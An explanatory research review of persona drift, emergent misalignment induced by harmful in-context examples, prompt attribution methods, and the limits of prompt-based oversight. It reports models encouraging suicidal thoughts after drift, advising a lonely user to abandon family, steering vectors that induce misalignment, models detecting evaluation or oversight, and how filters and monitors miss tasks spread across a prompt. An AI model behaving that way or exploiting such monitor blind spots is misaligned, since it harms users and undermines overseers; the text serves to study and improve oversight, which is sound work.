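A model's own character can change without any instruction to play a role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the average activations of three open models as they played 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They then subtracted the average over these roles from each model's average activations when answering normally. A model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close the model is to its default persona.

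Other models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their default persona when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody had asked them to adopt a different one.

During this drift, the model's position on the axis seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written, so the drift doesn't look like the steady accumulation in Bigelow's equation. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since the previous reply. The user's message does, though, depend on the conversation before it.

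To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues prevented the state h from falling below a threshold τ along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The formula raises the component of h along v to τ if it is below τ, and otherwise leaves h unchanged. With the best settings, this reduced harmful answers to a set of jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. But those prompts specify which persona the model should adopt. For personas that emerge from a conversation, the causal evidence consists of individual cases. In one, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting the drift mitigated this behavior.

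You also can't tell from the axis which persona has replaced the default. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

Changing roles can also alter how a model represents facts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. They replayed a conversation in which the model appears to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. Afterwards, the probe classified answers about chakras the wrong way round, while its results for basic science stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

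In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the probe's results flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. The results changed much less after science-fiction stories. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-playing better than a change in the model's beliefs. They probed the model's internal states only after the answer was already in the text, so they can't say whether those states cause the answers.

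### Narrow bad examples and broad bad answers

Emergent misalignment occurs when bad examples on one topic lead a model to behave harmfully on many. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model then did things like praise dictators. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same kind of code was presented as material for a security course.

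Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues then reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without training. Their prompts presented the bad answers as a pattern and left the next answer open, so the harmful content, the invitation to continue the pattern, or both could have caused the effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two possible causes in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*.

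Gemini 3.1 Pro received eight pieces of bad advice about either finance or extreme sports. The same advice appeared either as earlier answers by an assistant or as excerpts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions, 35 of them unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. Another model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over ten sets of advice.

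| Topic of the advice | Questions | Advice as an assistant's answers | Advice as documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Extreme sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% |

One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off friends and family at home after the demonstrations, but suggested learning some of the language and getting to know people after the documents. Human raters who did not know which prompt produced each answer found a gap of about the same size.

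Liu and colleagues next varied how they presented the financial advice. When they labelled the question-and-answer pairs as negative examples or as other people's cases, the rate of misaligned answers was below 1%, so the layout alone doesn't produce the effect. With a log of an assistant's answers, the rate was 3.9%, and adding a request to continue in the same manner raised it to 52.3%. Adding that request to the documents raised their rate from zero to 68.0%, but when the documents contained good advice, the request produced no misaligned answers. The effect therefore requires both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

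The apparent author of the bad advice matters in some models but not in others. The next table compares advice in the assistant's earlier turns with the same advice in a software tool's output.

| Model and topic | Assistant's turns: neutral | Assistant's turns: continue | Tool output: neutral | Tool output: continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
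| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini continued the pattern from either source, while Grok mostly did not continue it when it came from a tool. This comparison used only three sets of advice, and the difference for Grok was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

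Many models don't show the effect. With plain demonstrations, Grok gave misaligned answers 11–13% of the time, and Kimi K2.5 did so no more than about 6% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from each of these models, so they could have missed a rate of a few per cent. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect and mostly refused or became incoherent.

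### A persona, or following the context

Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context. A model has learned both to continue the patterns in its prompt and to avoid harm. On this account, it gives harmful answers when the first tendency outweighs the second, and it doesn't need to infer a character to do so. In their experiments, instructions to prioritise the context made the effect stronger, as this explanation predicts.

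Several of Liu's results also fit this explanation better than a simple persona account. Bad answers in the model's own earlier turns had almost no effect without a request to continue, though they should be the best evidence available if the model were inferring who it is. In another experiment, Gemini's misalignment rate fell from 40–56% to zero when the system message included an instruction to treat the harmful text as untrusted evidence, even though the user's message was identical.

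Gemini's rate was about 40% with two to eight examples of bad financial advice, but unexpectedly fell to between 8% and 14% with 32 or more, as the model refused more often. Bigelow's equation can't produce this decline, because every added example that fits the persona raises the persona's odds. A conflict between two tendencies could explain it if a long series of harmful examples also makes the model more cautious. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples in this test, so the particular examples they added could instead have caused the decline.

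The persona account better explains why the effect is so broad. A model that follows its context should give more bad financial advice, but it's less obvious why it should tell a lonely person to abandon their friends. It would have to continue a pattern as general as recklessness, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues also described a bad persona directly, without any examples. This produced misaligned answers 69% of the time for finance and 42% for sports, compared with 41% and 23% for demonstrations in the same experiment. A persona is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, but the demonstrations may work in another way.

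### Looking for a vector that causes the persona

The rates above come from behaviour alone. To find an internal cause, Liu and colleagues turned to gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and computed the direction

(harmful, continue − harmful, neutral) − (good, continue − good, neutral)

from its average activations in the four conditions. The direction distinguished the harmful prompts with a request to continue, even on new questions, and a direction from financial advice also worked for sports. But it didn't control the behaviour. Subtracting it lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to between 13% and 19%, no more than unrelated directions did, and adding it lowered the rate to 9% instead of raising it. A null result from one direction at one layer doesn't rule out an internal persona.

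Work on fine-tuning provides better causal evidence. Nadaf had Qwen 2.5 14B read identical responses after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. For each of four topics, the differences between the resulting states gave a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional state space. Adding the persona's directions to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so the removal may have blocked the training in general, not just its spread to other topics.

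In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues report similar control in four open models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The persona may not be a consistent character, though. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, and some of the resulting models gave harmful answers while still identifying as aligned AI systems.

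These vectors come from different sources, which limits what they can show about personas inferred from a prompt.

| Study | Source of the vector | Effect of changing the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues | Opposite answers to single questions | Changes how many examples the persona needs |
| Lu and colleagues | Default answers compared with 275 assigned roles | Fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks |
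| Nadaf | One response read as reckless or as cautious | Up to 45.4% misaligned answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Harmful examples in the prompt | No more than control directions |

Liu and colleagues were the only ones who took their vector from the examples that had produced the behaviour, and their vector was the only one that failed. The results with the other vectors show that a model can respond to an internal persona, but not that the examples in a prompt create one.

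Researchers could address this gap by extracting a task vector from harmful demonstrations and inserting it into a prompt that contains only an unrelated question. They could also remove Nadaf's directions while the model reads the demonstrations. Outside researchers can't access the activations of Gemini and Grok, where the effect is strongest, but gpt-oss-20B might be suitable because it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time when asked to continue the pattern.

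## Attributing behaviour to parts of the prompt

In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini gave misaligned answers 68% of the time when the prompt contained both harmful documents and a request to continue, but neither part had this effect alone. If we credit each part with the drop that follows from changing it, the credits add up to 136 percentage points, twice the actual effect.

Prompt attribution scores each part of a prompt, such as a token, sentence, document or demonstration, by how much it contributed to the output. People use the scores to check which source an answer came from, or to find a malicious instruction hidden in a long text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists the main existing approaches as gradients, models fitted to the effects of random removals, and fast approximations of removing one part at a time. These approaches measure different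 things, and they differ most when several parts jointly affect the output, as demonstrations of a task do.

### Removing one demonstration at a time

The problem is easy to calculate for the number prompt. Let v(S) be the probability that a model answers 25 to the query 5 when its prompt contains the set S of demonstrations. For an ideal learner that starts with equal priors on the seven rules, v(S) has the following values.

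| Demonstrations in the prompt | Rules that still fit | Probability of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1/7 |
| Any one | 3 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The removal score, also known as leave-one-out, compares the full prompt N with the prompt that lacks part i:

Rᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Leave-one-out attribution measures how much the output would change if one part of the prompt were removed. With 3→9 and 4→16 in the prompt, removing either one lowers the probability of 25 from 1 to 1/3, so each gets a score of 2/3. The scores add up to 4/3, although the two demonstrations together raised the probability by only 6/7. The sum is too large because each score includes the pair's joint effect, which is therefore counted twice.

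With all three demonstrations, removing any one leaves two, which still identify squaring, so every score is 0. These scores correctly measure the effect of removing a single demonstration, since the model would still have answered 25 without 3→9. The demonstrations do matter together, because removing all of them lowers the probability of 25 to 1/7.

Removal needs only one run of the model per part, plus one for the full prompt, but this still takes a lot of compute for long contexts. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds it up, partly by running a smaller model in place of the target, although smaller models' scores match the target's less closely. Researchers also have to choose how to remove a part. Deleting only the "9" from "3→9" would break the list's format, and the model might react to that as well as to the lost information. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*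 removes whole demonstrations by blocking attention to them in every layer, which leaves the other tokens in their original positions.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, considers every combination of parts. For n parts, it is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ [average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all sets S of k other parts], summed over k = 0 to n − 1

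A part's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the output when the parts are added in random order. In the prompt with two demonstrations, the first one added raises the probability from 1/7 to 1/3, a gain of 4/21. The second one added raises it by another 2/3, or 14/21. The average gain is 9/21, so each demonstration gets 3/7. With three demonstrations, the third one added contributes nothing, so each gets (4/21 + 14/21 + 0)/3, or 2/7. In both cases the scores add up to the total gain of 6/7, as Shapley values always do.

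Testing every combination of n parts takes 2ⁿ runs, so twenty demonstrations would need more than a million. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour predictor, for which exact Shapley values take little computation. The predictor finds the place in the context whose preceding text most resembles the text before the output token, and predicts the token that followed there.

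This works well when the answer is in the context. TokenShapley identified the source passage for 91–93% of marked answers on one benchmark, compared with 76–84% for a method based on similar hidden states. But a context token can receive positive credit only if it is identical to the output token. The number prompt contains no "25" and the country prompt contains no "Cairo", so no token in either could receive any. Because the method assumes that the model copied its answer, it can't explain an answer that the model inferred.

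### Fitting a simple model to random removals

*ContextCite* (2024) introduced a cheaper way to use many combinations. The procedure removes random sets of parts, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear model:

logit v(S) ≈ b + Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is the part's score. The logit of a probability p is log[p/(1 − p)], which suits a linear model better than p because it can take any value. The fit uses Lasso, a form of regression that pushes many weights to zero by penalising their total size. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this works with fewer removals than there are parts, because a response often depends on only a few sources. That assumption is more likely to hold for a question about one fact in a long document than for a task the model infers from a hundred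 demonstrations.

Fitting a model gives something slightly different, the weights that best predict the effect of removing parts at random. The table compares the results for the number prompt when the model is fitted to plain probabilities, with every combination counted equally and no penalty.

| Score | Two demonstrations: each | Two: total | Three demonstrations: each | Three: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
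| Removal | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 3/7 | 6/7 | 2/7 | 6/7 |
| Linear fit | 3/7 | 6/7 | 8/21 | 8/7 |

With three demonstrations, the fitted line predicts a probability of about 1.21 for the full prompt, which is impossible. Fitting the logit instead would keep the prediction below 1, but a sum of separate effects still couldn't capture that a third demonstration adds nothing once two are present.

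An interaction score measures what the sum misses. For two parts, it is

I₁₂ = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) = 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/7 = 10/21

Each demonstration alone adds 4/21, and having both adds a further 10/21, so more than half of the total gain comes from their interaction. With three demonstrations, each pair still has an interaction of 10/21, and a three-way term of −8/7 corrects for counting the same gain more than once.

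Checking every interaction is impractical for long prompts. *SPEX* (2025) can handle more than 1,000 parts by assuming that only a few interactions matter, but it needs tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) needs a tenth as many, using the observation that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same parts. Its scores reproduced the models' outputs 20% more faithfully than scores that treat each part separately.

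These methods can show that two demonstrations jointly affected the output, but not what the model learned from the combination. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) similarly criticises SPEX for a "persistent semantic gap". It notes that researchers compared the interactions SPEX found with a flat list of words that people had marked as relevant, which doesn't test whether the interactions make sense to a person.

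### Small changes and likely replacements

Gradient methods measure how the output v responds to a very small change in a token's vector x. The gradient norm, ‖∂v/∂x‖, is the size of that response, and "input times gradient" multiplies the gradient by the vector. These methods need one backward pass instead of many removals, but they describe the model's behaviour only for inputs close to the prompt it received.

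In a variation on the number prompt, suppose each demonstration has a strength s between 0 and 1, and a rule that contradicts the demonstration keeps a fraction 1 − s of the rule's weight. At full strength, the gradient with respect to each demonstration's strength is 2 when there are two demonstrations and 0 when there are three. Like removal, the gradient fails to detect the influence of the three demonstrations, because slightly weakening one has no effect when the other two determine the rule.

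Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a path from an empty baseline to the real input. On this example, they give the Shapley results of 3/7 and 2/7. But on real models, *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* found that integrated gradients were the least accurate of the gradient methods it tested, and suggested that the intermediate prompts along the path may no longer show the same task.

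Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, hide a token's identity instead of deleting it. For a prompt p and response r, the score of the token at position i is

Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / Σₜ P(r | p with t at i) · P(t | rest of p) ]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary and weights each by its probability at that position, given the rest of the prompt. We can compute these weights from the model's next-token probabilities using Bayes' rule. The score measures how much more likely the response is when the token is known than when it is hidden. In the prompt with two demonstrations, hiding the "9" lowers the probability of the answer 25 to 1/3, so the score is log 3, or about 1.1. With three demonstrations, the other two already imply that the hidden token is 9, so the score is 0.

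Shilpika and colleagues also compute the entropy of the hidden token, which is low when the rest of the prompt nearly determines it. When the score is near zero, low entropy suggests that the context implies the token, as with the "9", while high entropy suggests that the token is hard to guess but makes no difference. The ordinary removal score can't distinguish these two cases.

The experiments covered only seven prompts and eight small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. In one prompt, Llama 3.2 1B answered a question about a space probe incoherently, and part of the label "Passage" had a negative score, meaning other tokens would have made the response more likely. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a coherent answer. The researchers say their scores describe the probabilities of texts and don't explain the model's decision process.

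### Identical scores for a different rule

All these scores depend only on how the probability of one output changes, so they can't be used to identify the inferred rule. For example, the demonstrations could be replaced with 2→8, 3→27 and 4→64, with the query still 5 and seven possible rules: cube, times 4, plus 6, times 9, plus 24, times 16 and plus 60. Each demonstration fits three of these rules, but any two demonstrations together fit only "cube". The probability of the answer 125 is 1/7 with no demonstrations, 1/3 with one and 1 with two or three.

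Every removal, Shapley and interaction score is then the same as before, so a person who saw only the scores could not tell whether the model had squared or cubed. A reader can easily guess the rule here, but only by looking at the demonstrations and the output. The country prompt fits two relations, so the reader can't guess which one the model applied, and the scores could be identical for both.

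### When the context repeats itself

Long prompts often repeat information, for example when a search returns several documents that state the same fact. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score for such cases called RISE:

RISE(i) = I(Cᵢ; T | other parts) / Σⱼ I(Cⱼ; T | other parts)

Here I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much part Cᵢ reveals about the output T when all the other parts are already known. The aim is to stop a fact from gaining importance through repetition.

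The RISE paper illustrates its aim with three people who give directions to a café. Two say to turn left and one says to turn right. After a left turn, the paper argues, a good explanation should credit the first person who said left and give the second almost nothing. But the formula treats the two alike. If both give exactly the same advice, neither adds anything once the other is known, and the paper proves that exact duplicates both get zero. The three number demonstrations would also all get zero. RISE therefore prevents repeated information from getting too much credit, but sometimes gives it none.

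The experiments offer limited support. On 20 question-answering items, RISE scored 0.50 on a measure of how badly duplicates distort the credit, where lower is better. That was better than removal (0.73) but worse than attention (0.29). In a second test, with 30 items and GPT-2, a model from 2019, RISE and removal got the same results on both measures. This is unsurprising because both methods measure what a part adds when everything else is present.

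One example from the same paper shows how much attribution depends on what it is meant to measure. Removal assigned 92% of the credit to the user's question and 8% to one of three context passages. RISE assigned almost none to the question and divided the credit among the passages and the system instruction. Sengupta and colleagues regard the removal result as a failure because removing the question would disrupt any answer. But the model would not have given that answer without the question. To find out which passage supplied the fact, it makes sense to keep the question fixed and score only the passages.

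### What the model already knows

A demonstration or document can also get a low score because the model didn't need it. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* tested this on prompts with ten demonstrations, only one of which decides between two rules. Scoring demonstrations by the effect of removing them should always rank that one first. For Gemma 2 2B, it did so 92% of the time on one task but only 50–56% on four others. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

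The model's default rule explains much of this. In one of the four tasks, the output is either the character in a fixed position or the character that differs from the rest. Without the decisive demonstration, the model defaulted to position, so it was right 98% of the time when the rule was position and 0.5% when it was difference. Removing the demonstration therefore changed almost nothing in about half of the prompts. The low score accurately describes this model's behaviour, even though the demonstration is logically necessary to identify the rule. The default can't be the whole explanation, because another of the four tasks had a much weaker default and the score still reached only 51%.

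Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, distinguish two things that an attribution score might measure: whether the text of a passage contributed to the response, and whether the knowledge in it did. If the model has already learned a fact, deleting the passage that states it does not remove that fact from the model.

One study fine-tuned three models on the same set of cybersecurity documents to control what information the models had learned. For each of 1,987 questions, it built a context from three passages that the fine-tuned model had seen in training and three that it had not. It then scored the passages with four attribution methods, before and after fine-tuning. The rankings from before and after agreed only weakly, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and two random rankings of six passages would score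 about 0.33.

Trinh and colleagues consider this instability a failure, since a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. But the instability is a failure only if attribution is supposed to measure support. If attribution measures the effect of the text, the scores should change when the model learns the fact, because the text then has less effect. Fine-tuning may also alter the model in other ways, and the experiment doesn't show how much each method's rankings vary without fine-tuning.

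Their second result is harder to dispute. They used the scores to predict which passages the model had already learned, and no method did better than 0.52, where random guessing gives 0.5. Varying the threshold on the scores didn't help. A user therefore can't tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant or repeats what the model has already learned.

They also measured whether the top-ranked passages were sufficient and whether they were necessary:

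sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and a method called TracLLM, the top three passages had a sufficiency of 1.00 but a necessity of only 0.44. Those three passages alone gave the full benefit of the context, but the other passages without them still gave more than half of it. The number prompt shows a similar pattern when the scores use probability instead of accuracy. Any two of its three demonstrations together have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 7/9, while one alone has a sufficiency of 2/9 and a necessity of 0.

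Removing all the demonstrations at once distinguishes some of these cases. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed them. If the answer changes even though every individual removal score is zero, the demonstrations are redundant with one another. The check can't determine whether the text or the weights produced the answer when either would have been sufficient.

### What attention weights leave out

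Attention weights alone don't determine how much each position contributes to an attention head's output. The output at position i is a sum of terms Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ, so the contribution of position j depends on both the attention weight Aᵢⱼ and the transformed vector W xⱼ. A position with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.6, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2.

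The attention weight also doesn't measure what information the token passes on. Bakalova and colleagues' replacement test showed that the last token of a capitals prompt can receive its information from different countries without loss of accuracy. High attention to "Paris" therefore doesn't mean the model used the word "Paris".

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that differed only in what a rule or a piece of evidence said, such as an instruction to answer in one format or another. They then substituted parts of the attention computation from one prompt into the other. Substituting what the changed text contributed through attention recovered 74–94% of the text's effect on the response, while substituting the change in attention weights recovered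 at most 2%.

Attention weights can be more informative when some demonstrations in a prompt are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues found that the function vector heads then shift attention towards the clearer demonstrations. This shift shows which ones had more influence, but a researcher still has to find out what they conveyed.

A second experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a score for the final step can miss earlier ones. The models had to label film reviews or questions using labelled demonstrations. Substituting only the states at the label tokens recovered 91–99% of the demonstrations' effect, and substituting those at the input tokens recovered 2–11%. However, when the researchers kept the same inputs and labels but broke the pairing between them, the rate at which Qwen 2.5 7B followed the intended mapping for film reviews fell from 85% to 54%. The inputs did matter, but the states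 at the label tokens already contained information about them before the last token attended to those states.

The same thing happens with facts. Chen and colleagues used questions that need two passages, one to identify a person or thing and one to give the final fact about it. The table shows how far the correct answer's margin fell, in nats of log-probability.

| Model | First passage deleted | Final passage deleted | First passage weakened at the answer | Final passage weakened at the answer |
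|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.98 | 5.82 | 0.09 | 4.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.27 | 5.46 | 0.14 | 3.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.07 | 4.50 | 0.43 | 3.42 |

Deleting the first passage makes the answer worse, but weakening its direct link to the answer has almost no effect, because its influence reaches the answer through other positions. An attribution based only on the last step would omit a passage the answer depends on.

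### Following influence through written reasoning

Indirect influence matters more when a model writes out its reasoning, because each generated sentence becomes part of the context for the next. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model reason step by step before answering on the task where removal had worked best. Removal then ranked the decisive demonstration first only 11% of the time, about the rate of random guessing, and assigned 82% of its score to the reasoning.

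Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the influence back to the prompt. They score each generated sentence against everything before it, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest to add up to 1. The results form a matrix A, in which each row shows where one sentence's influence came from. The total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

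where I is the identity matrix. The term A counts direct influence, A² counts influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

Suppose a model reads two numerical demonstrations, writes "The rule is squaring" and then answers 25. Each demonstration accounts for half of the influence on the written sentence. That sentence accounts for 0.8 of the direct influence on the answer, and the query accounts for the other 0.2. Counting only direct influence would give the demonstrations no credit for the answer. Tracing the sentence's 0.8 back to the demonstrations gives each of them 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, with the remaining 0.2 credited to the query.

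Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured the fraction of necessary sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. Following the paths raised this fraction by 40% on average across five scoring methods and four models, and did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The largest gain was 134%, from 0.20 to 0.46, so even then more than half of the necessary sentences fell outside that range. The measure also favours methods that spread credit evenly.

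In a separate test, Walker and Ewetz deleted sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. Following the paths gave the best results in every comparison. But the graph has the same limits as the scores it is built from. If three demonstrations each get a removal score of zero for the written rule, that row of A contains nothing to scale. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a simplified picture of influence and don't claim that it reproduces the model's internal computation.

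*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores only local links, meaning how much each reasoning step depends on the steps and prompt text before it. It checks the scores by removing the top-ranked units, up to a fifth of those available, and measuring how much less likely the step becomes.

Written reasoning can make attribution easier because it may state the inferred rule. If the model writes "The rule is squaring", a token now names the task. The model may not have relied on that sentence, though, and one way to test this would be to change it to "The rule is tripling".

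### Which text mattered and what the model took it to mean

When a model infers a task from several demonstrations together, the prompt and the weights still determine the output probabilities, but the cause can't be divided into separate amounts for each token. In the number example, any two of the three demonstrations are sufficient, given this learner's priors. A list with one score per demonstration can't express this, because it is a fact about sets of demonstrations.

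That statement should include the priors. With the unequal prior used earlier, tripling starts out three times as likely as any other rule. After the two demonstrations 3→9 and 4→16, the learner is still certain that the answer is 25, but removal now gives 2/3 to 3→9 and 4/5 to 4→16, and the Shapley values are 17/45 and 23/45. The demonstration that rules out tripling gets more credit because tripling started out more likely. The prompt and the answer are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the learner's prior. In a language model, the weights play the role of the prior.

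Attribution can in principle find the sets of prompt parts that jointly affect the output, though the search can take a lot of computation. It identifies which text mattered, but it doesn't show how the model interpreted that text. The easiest way to investigate this is to keep the demonstrations and vary the query. For example, squaring and multiplying by 5 both turn 5 into 25, but if the model answers 49 for 7 and 64 for 8, squaring is a much better explanation. This method works even for closed models, but it only shows how the model behaves on the queries tested, so it cannot distinguish two rules that agree on all of them.

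Internal evidence could show what happens between the text and the behaviour. A researcher could extract a transferable representation from the full prompt, then remove demonstrations in every combination and measure how both the representation and the answer change. This would attribute the inferred task itself to parts of the prompt, for example by showing that two demonstrations together produced a state that makes the model square numbers. None of the attribution studies described here does this.

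Chen and colleagues recorded how the final state changed when a prompt contained one written rule instead of another, then added this change to the final state for the prompt with the other rule. The model then chose the first rule's token in 94–100% of cases, compared with 5–31% when they added a change from a mismatched rule. This links part of the prompt to an internal state, and that state to behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the state represents the rule. Both prompts ended in the same query, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, so the state could have represented the chosen token instead.

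This combined approach depends on finding a usable representation, and for tasks such as counting, researchers have not found a single vector that represents the task well. Attribution can still identify which demonstrations mattered, but researchers then have to use the model's answers to infer how it interpreted them.

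## Overseeing a model by reading its prompts

People who supervise a deployed model can see the text it received, but the text alone doesn't show how the model interpreted it. Prompt-based oversight means judging from that text what a model will do or why it did something. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Reviewers read prompts at all three stages.

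### Filters, reviews and second readers

The practices differ mainly in how much text they consider at once.

| Practice | What it examines | When a task is spread over the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword or pattern filter | Single words or strings | Misses the task if no word names it |
| Classifier on segments | One message, document or demonstration at a time | Misses the task if each segment looks ordinary |
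| System prompt review | The developer's standing instructions | Misses whatever the later conversation implies |
| Log review | Saved transcripts, usually after a filter | Depends on whether the filter passes the transcript on |
| Second model | The whole prompt | Can infer a task, but perhaps a different one |

Distributed task inference weakens filters meant to predict what the model will do, but not filters that look for leaked passwords or the name of a nerve agent, which only need to detect particular words.

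Suppose a bank gives a model four earlier loan decisions and asks it to decide a fifth in the same way.

| Applicant | Income | Years in current job | Area | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40,000 | 6 | North | approve |
| 2 | £40,000 | 2 | South | refuse |
| 3 | £55,000 | 7 | North | approve |
| 4 | £55,000 | 1 | South | refuse |
| New | £50,000 | 8 | South | ? |

Each record is an ordinary decision, so a check that reads them one at a time finds nothing to flag. Comparing them rules out income, since applicants with the same income got different decisions, but leaves two simple rules: approve people who have been in their job for several years, or approve people from the North. A second model that reads the whole prompt might infer the first rule and report no problem, even if the supervised model follows the second and refuses the new applicant because of where they live.

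More careful reading won't resolve this, because the records fit both rules and the choice between them comes from the supervised model's weights. Running that model again with only the applicant's area changed would resolve it for this applicant. The second reader can still help by listing the rules that fit and suggesting which changes to try.

### How well the argument fits the evidence

Liu and colleagues' experiments with harmful advice show that the content of a prompt may reveal little about how a model will respond. Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave misaligned answers when bad financial advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, but almost never when the same advice appeared as documents. A classifier that scored each piece of advice separately would rate the two prompts the same. Some other models never gave misaligned answers, so a reviewer also has to know which model will receive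 the prompt.

But those prompts support only part of the argument, because every piece of advice was openly bad and a content filter could have caught it. A direct test would use demonstrations that each pass the filter but together specify something it should block, as the loan decisions do.

There is better evidence that two models can interpret the same text differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which open models had to judge from a prompt whether they were under their developer's oversight. Rewording the prompts in neutral terms significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 36 models, and it pushed different models in opposite directions. So a paraphrase that makes the monitor more accurate could make the supervised model less accurate, or the reverse.

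In another experiment, 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters read whole conversations and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. Nayan and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model reached 0.714, and people had reached 0.819 on such conversations in earlier work. The strongest closed models would probably do better, but the human score suggests that the text often doesn't show whether a conversation is a test.

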